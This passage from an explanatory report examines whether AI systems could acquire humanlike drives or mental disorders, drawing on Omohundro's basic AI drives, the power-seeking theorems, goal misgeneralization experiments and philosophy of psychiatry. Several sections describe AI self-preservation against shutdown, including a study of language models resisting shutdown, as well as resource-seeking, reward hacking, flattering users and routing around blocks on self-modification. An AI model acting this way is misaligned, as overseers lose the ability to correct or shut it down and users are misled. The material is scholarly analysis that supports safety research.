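Slate's *The philosophical argument against artificial intelligence killing us all* (2016) goes further, claiming that an AI without feelings could not want to do anything at all. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a good counterexample. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that it had no passion for chess. A promising human player who lost all desire to win would play much worse, but Deep Blue did not need that desire because it played by searching through enormous numbers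 of possible moves. Some of its moves still looked inspired, such as a 1996 pawn sacrifice that Kasparov called "wonderful and extremely human". So a machine can pursue a result stubbornly, and even look human while doing so, without having feelings about it.

According to the Slate argument, as soon as an AI did want something, it would have to live with rewards and punishments, including ours, and would develop a humanlike moral sense to survive. This claim is open to the detached lever objection. Punishment may help give a child a conscience, but the child can already feel guilt and shame, and a learner that can't feel them might only learn not to get caught.

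Several of Watts's readers replied that a clever machine like Skynet would protect itself without being afraid, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine pursuing it keeps running. "No limbic system required," one wrote. This reply defeats Watts's argument that Skynet would leave us alone, but not his claim about fear, since a machine that protects itself to reach another goal is acting on a reason rather than out of fear.

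His claim about fear has a different weakness, because a tendency may not have a brain part of its own. Another reader quoted a speech from Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One*, in which a scientist says that nobody has found an organ of aggression. The scientist suggests that aggression emerges when a creature is both defensive and intelligent, because it notices threats early and acts against them first. The speech is fiction and not evidence about real animals, but its reasoning shows why a list of missing brain parts cannot rule out a tendency that other parts could produce together.

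### Machinery that nobody wrote

All these arguments were made about designed machines, but AI developers now mostly train their systems. An engineer chooses the layout of a network, the examples it learns from and the rule that scores it. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Evolution, also a long process of trial and correction, produced anger in animals without a programmer. The fact that instincts do not appear in source code by themselves is therefore not enough to show that training could not produce them.

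In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write out, line by line, the code for an AI that resented them. One reader objected that programs generally do things nobody explicitly coded, so an AI might resent its programmers even if nobody wrote code for resentment. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, saying that he had never denied this and only doubted that *humanlike* drives would emerge on their own. The objector accepted this reading but still thought the passage was easy to misread.

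Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a "grown" AI would depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the grown AI would also depend on how the programmers had made the young AI depend on its environment. He argued that every change inside the AI would result from a program written by a person, or by a program that a person had written.

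His reply is true of any computer, including one that trains a neural network. But it makes it sound as if programmers directly decide how an AI responds to its upbringing. In a trained network they decide this only indirectly, and may discover the response by watching what the network does. The same training can both create the response and trigger it. For example, an AI that played with others for a million rounds might learn to treat players well if they had treated it well, even though nobody had written a rule about kindness.

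Yudkowsky briefly considered an AI closer to today's in a footnote to his 2001 work. He suggested that a fairly stupid AI that had read a lot of human literature might quickly come up with the idea of punching back. He thought it would have little sense of context, so it might just as easily try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse them of not loving it. He regarded this as a dangerous defect rather than a way for an AI to acquire human drives. Language models learn from human writing before anything else, so that writing is now one of the main ways they might acquire such drives. One recent commenter on the 2008 argument proposed trying parenting methods on language models, such as starting with children's books before moving on to technical and morally complicated texts.

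### Different ways to do the work

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, updates the sceptical case. *Resources for Chapter 2* describes modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives an example of a drive that nobody programmed. Training often reinforced language models for flattering their users, and the models seem to have ended up with something like an urge to flatter, which the supplement compares to a squirrel's instinct for hoarding nuts. This urge can do real harm to users at risk of psychosis.

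The sceptics now argue that training may produce drives, but that these are unlikely to be human ones, because an emotion is only one of many ways to do a useful job. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare emotions to the blood in an arm. A robot arm runs on electricity, so it does not fail without blood as a human arm would, though someone who had seen only living arms might expect it to.

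Their most detailed example, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, is curiosity. People investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out. An AI could instead estimate what the information would be worth. In the usual textbook form,

$$\text{value of information} = \sum_i p_i\,b_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the answer turns out to be *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is how much better the agent would do if it knew that answer than if it acted on what it already believed. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an odd patch of ground hides something worth 200. Looking is then worth 2, so the AI should look if this costs it less than 2.

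One might object that curiosity often brings benefits nobody could have estimated. The reply in the supplement is that a mind could also learn that odd things are sometimes valuable for reasons that aren't obvious. It could then make a policy of always checking strange noises, and of checking discoloured ground when this took little effort. It might do better than we do, since human curiosity took shape long before science. People tend to find an angry thunder god more interesting than the mathematics of lightning, though the mathematics is far more useful.

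A similar argument applies to boredom. An agent with limited time has to decide how long to keep trying new things before it settles on the best one it has found. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe once, then eat the best one until the end of time. People would find this unbearable, but the AI would be doing well by its own standards. It would no more want a pill that made it curious than we would want one that made opening car doors delightful, since most of us open car doors only to get into the car.

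They accept that some AIs may not calculate in this way. Language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and an AI that was rewarded early on for exploring might develop an instinct to explore. Training might also produce stranger tastes, such as a liking for code that uses memory elegantly. They expect such instincts to be messy in different ways from ours.

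How likely human-like drives are therefore depends on how much the AI's task narrows the possibilities. Chess narrows them very little, because an AI can win without thinking like a person. Predicting what a frightened or jealous person will write next may narrow them much more, and a network might do it best by tracking something that works like fear or jealousy. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* argues that an AI imitating a drunk does not become drunk. That is true, because drunkenness requires alcohol, but it is less clear that an AI could imitate a grudge without having one. An AI that imitated a resentful person in every situation, including those where it could do real damage, would have a lasting tendency to take revenge, and the remaining question would be what process inside it produced that tendency.

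### Empathy as an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares consider empathy an especially lucky result of human evolution. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Other brains are complicated, but each ancestor had a similar brain and could use it to imitate what someone else was thinking. This imitation was never fully separate from the ancestor's own feelings, which may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe.

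An AI trained on human text has no human-like body or brain to start from, so it has to build its model of people from scratch. It could learn to predict someone's pain very accurately without wincing itself. Even evolved aliens might lack general kindness. If they were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups, they might have evolved to care about relatives according to exactly how much ancestry they shared, and not to care about strangers at all.

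The objection that the AI is too unlike us is weaker for a simulated society, because agents with the same design have similar minds and could use themselves as models of their neighbours, just as our ancestors may have done. They still might not care about one another. In a 2023 essay, Beren Millidge argued that empathy follows naturally from the way a brain learns to predict rewards, and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. If the learned sense of what is bad for oneself spreads to similar situations, it may also respond when somebody else is in trouble. *Against empathy-by-default* answers that being hurt and seeing someone else hurt are not very similar overall, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that have something in common, as when a person likes feta but dislikes tofu, although both are white and crumbly.

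If Millidge is right, simulated agents that grew up together might acquire some empathy without a special instinct for it. His critic's view implies that they would need something more, such as the inborn detectors in Cannell's proposal. The tofu example shows that a brain can distinguish two similar things, but not that a young brain would do so before it had a reason to. An agent competing with its neighbours would soon have a reason, since what is bad for them is often good for it.

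*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* notes that some people, on hearing that AIs have never lived in tribes, want to build tribal worlds to train them in. The supplement's discussion of culture gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the belief that all souls are equal before God played a real part in the movement to end slavery, and that humanity might not have arrived at universal kindness by another route. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have drifted further from ours each time. A simulated tribe might therefore start under the same pressures as our ancestors and still end up with different values.

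### Whether a mind could repair itself

If an AI did acquire a fear or a compulsion, it might be able to look inside itself and remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic drive for curiosity might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. In 2015 two people discussed online whether an AI could deal with emotional trouble the same way.

One of them, who had been reading about emotional healing in people, wondered how an AI might heal. The other was optimistic, arguing that an emotional response would be a calculation like any other and that the AI should be able to inspect and adjust it. The optimist thought that giving an AI a hidden subconscious would be both stupid and malicious, and that the most likely motive would be to control it in secret. The optimist also thought that breakdowns under uncertainty were easy to prevent. Robots in Isaac Asimov's stories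 have nervous breakdowns when they cannot resolve a conflict between their rules, but they could rank the options as equal and pick one at random.

The questioner replied that an AI would probably have quick reactions that take little computation, as well as slower thinking, and that it could not keep track of all of itself because this "would take its whole capacity and then some". That seems right, since a complete record of the AI's state would take up as much room as the AI, which would then have to track the record too. But the AI might not need a complete record. It could examine itself a piece at a time if it knew roughly where to look, just as a mechanic can repair a car's brakes without knowing what every other part is doing.

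Finding the right place may be harder. Training can hide part of an AI's mind from it without anybody intending this, though the optimist assumed that only a designer would do so. The chess program Stockfish contains a neural network that evaluates positions without searching ahead. The network can probably recognize weak pawn formations to some extent, but *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* notes that nobody knows for sure. An AI that could read every number in its own network would still have to work out what the numbers meant.

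The AI would also have to recognise the fault as a fault. The questioner imagined a friendly AI that has to fend off hostile ones early in its life and must later decide how much surveillance is too much. The optimist suggested that it estimate the size of the threat, give the problem the resources it deserved and move on. The questioner pointed out that its early experience would affect the estimate. If one of Meacham and Bergstrom's wrongly fearful foxes inspected its own reasoning, it would find no error, because its fear came only from bad luck.

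An AI may be even less likely to repair a compulsion if it has come to want it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly foresee that it would be glad to have become a mind that pursued happiness, but it would still refuse to change, because the change would mean fewer cubes. We might call this an obsession, but the AI would consider curing it harmful. An AI that did change its goals might also change its standards for judging the result, and then, as the questioner noted, it might not know which earlier version of itself to go back to.

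By the end, the optimist had concluded that an AI without good self-monitoring from the start would probably die out, go insane or fixate on a single narrow goal. The questioner answered that this had been the original worry. People have an evolved capacity to heal, and designing one for a very different kind of mind would be hard, if it is possible at all. The sceptics' own reasoning supports this. If an AI cannot have human fear without the machinery for it, we should not expect it to recover as humans do without the machinery for that.

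## The case for drives and malfunctions that are not human

Those who hold the third main position expect any capable AI, however it grew up, to protect itself and gather resources as means to its goals, and to break down in ways that are not human. Watts's readers similarly expected Skynet to protect itself without being afraid. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed resentful AIs as science fiction. They worried instead that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

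### A robot that only wants to play chess

Omohundro (2007) gave the best-known form of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expects any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In this report's terms, these are mostly instrumental goals, since the AI would pursue them only as a means to its other goals. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

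The robot has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. But a mistake that changed its goals would also affect every later game. The robot would therefore study itself closely before changing anything, and spell out its goals so that later versions could preserve them.

An AI that could inspect its own design would also remove contradictions from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever without being better off, and a clever opponent can take their money as they do. Evolution and markets put pressure only on faults that some competitor is currently exploiting. The AI could look for every fault, so if Omohundro is right, a mature AI should have fewer irrational habits than any evolved creature.

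Like the AI that wanted only titanium cubes, an AI that loves books would guard against any change that would make it want to burn them. The chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro says a chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", but the likeness is only in behaviour. If the robot's goal were simply that somebody should play good chess, and a better robot was ready to take over, it would have a reason to switch itself off, whereas a frightened person would still be frightened even with a replacement ready.

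One of his exceptions comes closer to a human drive. An AI in conflict with others might deliberately give itself a desire to punish anyone who harmed it, even if doing so left it worse off, and then reveal that desire to deter them. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would refuse an instinct for hitting back, but he considered only the time the instinct would save, and deterrence could be much more valuable. After the change, the AI would retaliate even when it gained nothing, so it would at least act like someone with a grudge. But the plan works only if the AI's rivals can verify what it wants.

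Omohundro doubts that designers could block self-improvement by giving an AI a revulsion at changing its own code. He expects the AI to treat the revulsion as an obstacle and perhaps build another agent to change the code, much as someone with a fear of spiders might ask a friend to remove one.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider a world with a finite number of situations, all visible to the agent and each with a reward. The agent always acts to get the most reward. Keeping the world the same, they rearrange the rewards among the situations and ask how often the best actions avoid shutdown.

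In their main example, the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. The left room has one spot where it can stay indefinitely, and the right room has two. Suppose only its long-run average reward matters. If an arrangement of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the spots on the right makes that spot the best place to be. Every arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, so at least half of all arrangements favour staying on.

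Because there are three spots to swap with, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure for this example to at least three quarters. The figure can be much higher in richer worlds. In Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice. This result depends only on the number of other possible outcomes, not on the game's normal score.

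Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation *s* as

$$\text{power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{*}(s) - R(s)\big]$$

*V\*<sub>R</sub>(s)* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards under reward function *R*, with later rewards discounted by *γ*, and 𝔼<sub>R</sub> is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent can't change the reward for its current state, and the fraction keeps the total finite when the future counts for almost as much as the present. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two spots, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. Cannell's empowerment is similar, but it measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about rather than how well the agent could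 do on average across many goals.

Gaining power is not always the best move. In another small world that Turner and colleagues describe, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proved that avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal, but only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also notes that agents that learn are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information. The theorems don't imply that an agent wants to survive. An agent may get no reward for being on, and may avoid shutdown only because its rewards come from things it can reach while it is on.

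### Objections to the argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Omohundro conflates two claims, that something is useful for nearly every goal and that an agent with several goals will pursue it. The first can be true when the second is false. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

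He begins his objection to the theorems by supposing that a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either agents would enter, which would make the danger easy to remove, or they would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose.

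Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a mugger's values, but that does not mean he could easily have become a mugger. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. An agent's values depend on how it learned them.

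Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts Omohundro's premise that exploitation would force every advanced agent into consistent preferences. He still defends a modest version of Omohundro's conclusion. Power is useful for a very wide range of goals, but in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks predictions are more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Cannell's test worlds, in which one agent eventually decides everyone's fate, would be an example.

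Self-preservation may be a less general drive than it seems. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, considers agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow concluded that we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will make choices that promote its survival.

These objections are strongest against predictions about an AI whose goals and training are unknown. They matter less for an agent raised in a simulated world where death ends all further reward, since training will usually teach it to stay alive. But the world's designer could also reward the agent for shutting down on request, and it might learn to do that instead.

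### Removing the reason

A want in itself can look exactly like an instrumental goal. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines the two by what an agent maximises. An agent that wants to survive for its own sake maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\Big]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 at every step at which the agent is alive and 0 afterwards. An agent for which survival is only useful maximises

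$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r_t\Big]$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is its reward at step *t*, such as a point for each brick it lays. As long as it has to be alive to lay bricks, both agents will avoid danger.

The way to distinguish them is to remove the reason and see whether the behaviour stops. Suppose a robot has to build a wall of 50 bricks, and laying each brick takes 2 units of energy. It has already stored 100 units but keeps collecting more in case some leak away. It should collect another unit if

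$$w + p\,b > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the wall will need the extra unit, *b* is how much the unit is worth if so, *c* is the cost of collecting it, and *w* is any value the robot places on energy for its own sake. Let *p* be 5 percent, *b* be 10 and *c* be 0.1. The wall alone makes the unit worth 0.5, so a robot with a *w* of 0 will collect it, and so will a robot with a *w* of 0.3.

If the robot's arm runs on mains power, the wall no longer needs stored energy and the middle term drops to zero. The first robot stops, because another unit would subtract 0.1 and add nothing. The second continues, because 0.3 is still more than 0.1.

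This test can go wrong in several ways. A robot that doesn't know about the mains will keep hoarding because of a false belief. A robot may also have another use for energy, such as building the next wall or keeping itself running, and energy has so many uses that it is hard to rule them all out. Collecting should take almost no effort, because otherwise a robot with a *w* of 0.05 would stop even though it likes energy a little. And a robot that hoards from habit, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food that disgusted them, may carry on for a while and then stop as it learns that the extra energy brings no reward.

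For survival, the equivalent is to ensure that the task will go just as well whether or not the agent survives. Altman is right that two agents can look the same in most environments, but this change should make them behave differently. He proposes looking for the difference in a statistical model of an agent's recorded behaviour. In simple grid worlds, his method correctly classified every agent in the main evaluation, but it wrongly flagged 40 percent of one group of controls, whose behaviour was highly disordered.

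Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes self-preservation in current AI agents to their goals rather than a survival instinct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, take the same view but found a more complicated pattern. They put 15 language models through scenarios in which a simulated person lets the model decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down. The models acted to preserve themselves in 26 percent of the trials, with rates from 4 to 64 percent. Some cited the task as their reason and others cited their own fate. Four changes to the scenarios reduced self-preservation justified by the task, but only one, lowering what the model stood to lose, reduced self-preservation justified by the model's fate. If the task were the only motive, it would be odd for some models to cite their own fate. But those models may only be extrapolating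 from text, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

### When a means becomes a want

Experiments on simpler learners come close to the test with the wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. Agents gained a point for each apple and lost one for touching a monster. Shields earned no points, but if a monster ran into an agent that had one, both the monster and the shield disappeared. Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. Others trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, which gave them time to destroy all the monsters and then act in a world without them.

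Shah and colleagues then ran all the agents for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. Agents trained on short episodes kept collecting them and so got fewer apples. These agents could see the whole grid, so missing information does not explain their behavior. Training had never rewarded them for collecting shields, but shields had been useful throughout their short episodes, and the agents had learned to seek them whether or not they were useful.

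Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in an agent rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had.

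Training often fails to prevent this because it gives the agent no reason to learn the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that seeks only chests with one that also seeks keys. They behave similarly in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that also seeks keys makes long detours. More varied experience helps. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

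Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, who mostly care about things like food and love rather than how many descendants they have. Their results are good evidence for the third position. A machine can come to want a means for its own sake, much as our ancestors did, but which things it comes to want depends on its own world. A child who grew up among these monsters might also hoard shields, but few people would try to pick up a picture of a key.

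### Scoring without doing the task

A learner may also pursue its score instead of the task the score is meant to measure. Omohundro points out that if the chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in its win counter, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. He compares this to rats that pressed a button connected to the pleasure centres of their brains and refused food. He thinks a robot whose goal is to win actual games would not have this problem.

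An agent can do something like this without access to its counter. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but learned to put a bucket over its head, because it lost points for every dry tomato it could see. The best-known loop comes from a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored higher than human players usually did.

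Like Prasad's agent on the drug square, the boat was doing well by the score it learned from, although it looks addicted. It had none of the runaway growth in value that Redish proposed for drugs, and a large enough reward for finishing the race might have corrected its behavior.

### Learners that can no longer learn

Other faults damage learning itself. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. The program stores the robot's experiences and trains a neural network on them repeatedly, normally making one adjustment for each new step. In one version, after the first 100 steps, they made 100,000 adjustments using only those steps, then continued training as usual. Almost a million steps later, the robot had still not recovered.

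The network had overfitted, meaning it had adapted so closely to a few early examples that it could not make good use of later ones. In a second experiment, with nine adjustments per step, the robot again learned poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all of its stored experience to a fresh network, which quickly learned to run almost as well as possible. This ruled out a lack of useful experience as the cause of the robot's poor learning.

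The robot already had the evidence but could not learn from it, so its fault is quite different from the mistaken fear of Meacham and Bergstrom's foxes, which lacked evidence.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues erased some or all of the network at regular intervals but kept the stored experience. On a set of movement tasks, this raised the typical score of one common learning method from 501 to 656 and that of another from 569 to 762. When the first method made 32 adjustments per step, erasing the network more than doubled its score. Erasing the stored experience as well did a lot of harm, which fits a warning by Behzadan and colleagues that deleting an agent's memories might make it worse. No therapist can do what the successful remedy does, which is to delete what the network has learned from its memories while leaving the memories intact.

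In some runs the network's estimates of future reward grew far too high and stayed there for hundreds of thousands of steps. This can happen because the network learns partly from its own estimates, so one error can lead to another. Unlike the rising values of Redish's simulated addicts, these overestimates came from the learning method rather than from any reward in the environment.

Standard networks can also lose the ability to learn as they train on a long series of tasks, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. In one series, where each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, accuracy fell from about 89 percent on an early task to about 77 percent on the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear model can manage. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units. Others had found a related decline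 in networks that learn from their own estimates, and Nikishin and colleagues suspect that it makes early experience more damaging.

### Whether a bad start is a human fault too

A bad start that spoils later learning also sounds human, and Nikishin and colleagues took their name for it, "primacy bias", from psychology. They imagine a guitarist who has practised a difficult passage with poor technique. A friend shows him a better technique, which he understands and could use well, but he slips back into the old one in rehearsals. They add that people tend to generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones, and that some skills are harder to learn after a certain age. They conclude that artificial agents show the same bias.

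But these examples may not share a cause. Someone who pays little attention to later facts may never take them in, whereas the robot had stored all its later experiences. The guitarist is a closer match because he knows the better technique and still doesn't use it.

One way to test whether people have the same fault as the robot is to vary repetition. In the robot, the damage grows with the number of adjustments the network makes for each experience. If people are similar, going over a bad first lesson many times should make it harder to learn from a good second one, even if both lessons stay the same. How far the damage spreads would also matter. The robot could not learn to run properly at all, but someone with a wrong first impression of a neighbour can usually still get to know other people.

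There would be a good case for a shared fault if repetition and spread had the same effects in people as in networks. If the only similarity is that early events have too much influence, the resemblance is loose, because different processes can produce that. For example, early experience also has too much influence on the learner that loses 9 points on its first visit to a good place and never goes back, even though it has no neural network to overfit.

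## What would show that a machine shares a human fault

Some writers have asked whether a machine could be mentally ill at all. In *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, Ashrafian (2016) imagines military robots that will not return to combat after a battle. One complains of a lack of energy although its battery is normal, criticises itself and considers destroying itself. Another avoids anything that resembles combat, keeps trying to control the temperature and humidity around it, and asks for a priest. A third hears orders that nobody gave. Engineers find no fault in any of them, but a diagnostic system made for people identifies depression, post-traumatic stress and psychosis.

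Ashrafian holds that all conscious beings, and only conscious beings, can become mentally ill. He warns against the circular argument that robots can be ill because they are conscious and are conscious because they are ill. Yet he also suggests that diagnosing an AI with a mental illness might confirm that it is conscious. The logic is sound if only conscious beings can be ill, but it is little use in practice, because until we know that a robot is conscious, we cannot tell whether it is depressed in his sense or only behaves as depressed people do.

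Clarke (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a conference abstract in the psychiatric journal *BJPsych Open*, argues that a future AI with general intelligence could be mentally ill because it will be a person, and people can suffer from mental illness. He defines a person as a conscious entity that can generate new knowledge. To support the claim that such an AI will be a person, he points out that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, and he thinks that a successful simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious.

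Even if he is right about that, he has shown only that one kind of AI, a simulated brain, would be a person. An AI built differently might not be conscious. The first premise has a similar gap. Everyone we know to have been mentally ill had a human brain, so the illness may depend on the brain rather than on being a person. Clarke infers that brains must not be fundamental to mental illness, since an AI would run on silicon, but this assumes that the AI would fall ill.

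### Harm and function in a machine

Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a harmful dysfunction does not mention consciousness. He defines a dysfunction as "the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function" (quoted in Fagerberg, 2022, *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*). A natural function is an effect that helps to explain why the mechanism evolved. Hearts evolved because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, so a heart that cannot pump is dysfunctional.

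An evolved agent can meet this condition literally. In Bejjani and colleagues' world, agents use their compass to return to the water because ancestors that did so survived. If a mutation ruined this ability and an agent died of thirst on land, a mechanism would have failed to do what it was selected for.

It is harder to say whether the agent was harmed. *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?* (Wakefield and Conrad, 2019) leaves that judgement to social values, and we have few settled ones about simulated creatures. *What are Mental Disorders?* takes the harm condition to require considerable suffering or distress, which would make consciousness necessary again. But Wakefield's own wording also covers the loss of a benefit. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan have wellbeing whether or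 not they are conscious. On one common theory, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are fulfilled. If an AI really has desires, a compulsion that frustrates them could harm it even if it feels nothing.

Function is also hard to establish for a trained network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, so that the function of a network's internal numbers is whatever they did to reduce its errors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) accepts that these networks go through something like learning, but finds it less clear that they go through the right kind of selection.

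Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which a company sold as a wallpaper cleaner until children started playing with it. A language model that writes panicky sentences where a person would panic is working properly if its function is to predict human text, but it may be malfunctioning if later training has given it the function of helping users.

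Some philosophers doubt that software can break. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that a program can have unwanted side effects but, unlike a worn-out machine, cannot fail to do what it is supposed to do. A related view holds that every software fault is either a hardware failure or a design error. De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can’t Software Malfunction?* that engineers lack the control this view assumes, because programs have become too complex for anyone to find every fault. Their reply seems even stronger for a trained network, since nobody wrote the rules it follows.

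Ashrafian's engineers found nothing wrong with the robots, which also proves little. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz thought a disease required a physical fault, so on his view the robots would not be ill. But Fagerberg recounts the philosopher David Papineau's example of a word processor that deletes a passage whenever the user tries to double-space it. The program is faulty even though every circuit works correctly. Wakefield and Papineau think a mind can similarly go wrong in a healthy brain. Fagerberg disagrees, because evolution selected brains for what minds do, whereas nobody designed computer chips for double-spacing. If she is right, a machine, unlike a person, can have a purely "mental" fault.

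Wakefield's definition is hard to apply when a mechanism works normally and the result is still bad. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, discusses Wakefield's case of a gosling that sees a fox just after hatching, takes it for its mother, follows it around and dies young. Wakefield calls this a dysfunction because the gosling's attachment mechanism evolved to find its mother. One could equally say that the mechanism was sound and the surroundings were wrong, as when someone without a spacesuit can't breathe in space. Wakefield answers that the wrong attachment permanently changes how the gosling develops. He would find it harder to count Meacham and Bergstrom's wrongly fearful foxes as disordered, because they followed the best possible strategy and a few good burrows would have corrected their fear.

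A more basic objection to defining disorder by evolved functions is that many mental functions are by-products of adaptations, as Lilienfeld and Marino (1995) point out in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*. Reading, for example, is too recent for selection to have produced it, yet losing the ability to read is surely a fault. *Four Ways of Going Right* describes another sense of function, which is whether someone copes at school, at work and with other people. This sense is easy to apply to an AI with a job, but a chatbot could do its job badly for many reasons besides a human-like fault.

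So a machine could have a disorder by any of these standards without having a human one, just as two hearts can fail for different reasons, one because of a leaking valve and the other because of a blocked artery. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* describes 45 "AI diseases", drawn from reports of real failures and arranged in chapters like a psychiatric manual. This is close to the catalogue Behzadan and colleagues wanted, and it may help engineers recognise recurring problems. But grouping failures by their symptoms and effects does not show that an AI's "addiction" works like a gambler's.

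### Three things to establish

Psychiatrists faced the same problem when they compared amphetamine psychosis with schizophrenia. Schulz and Scheuber recount that in 1958 Connell described 42 amphetamine users whose psychosis looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later gave volunteers high doses of amphetamine, and the volunteers became psychotic within hours or days and recovered within days of stopping. The resemblance suggested a shared mechanism but did not prove one. The psychiatrist Solomon Snyder offered better evidence, arguing that the drugs that relieved schizophrenia also relieved amphetamine psychosis.

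Schulz and Scheuber propose three requirements for claiming that a machine shares a human psychiatric process. The evidence should establish that something in the machine's history changed it, that only a shared process explains the change, and that the change fits one theory of the human process better than it fits rival theories.

For the first, the control is an identical copy that did not go through the history. A person's earlier self can't be tested again, but an engineer can save the machine as it was and run both versions many times. Researchers should also record whether the machine lost an ability or only changed its choices, and whether the change lasts. If a chatbot sounds anxious after reading a sad story but recovers as soon as someone opens a new conversation, the anxious tone came from having the story in the conversation, and the chatbot itself did not change or acquire a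 lasting fear.

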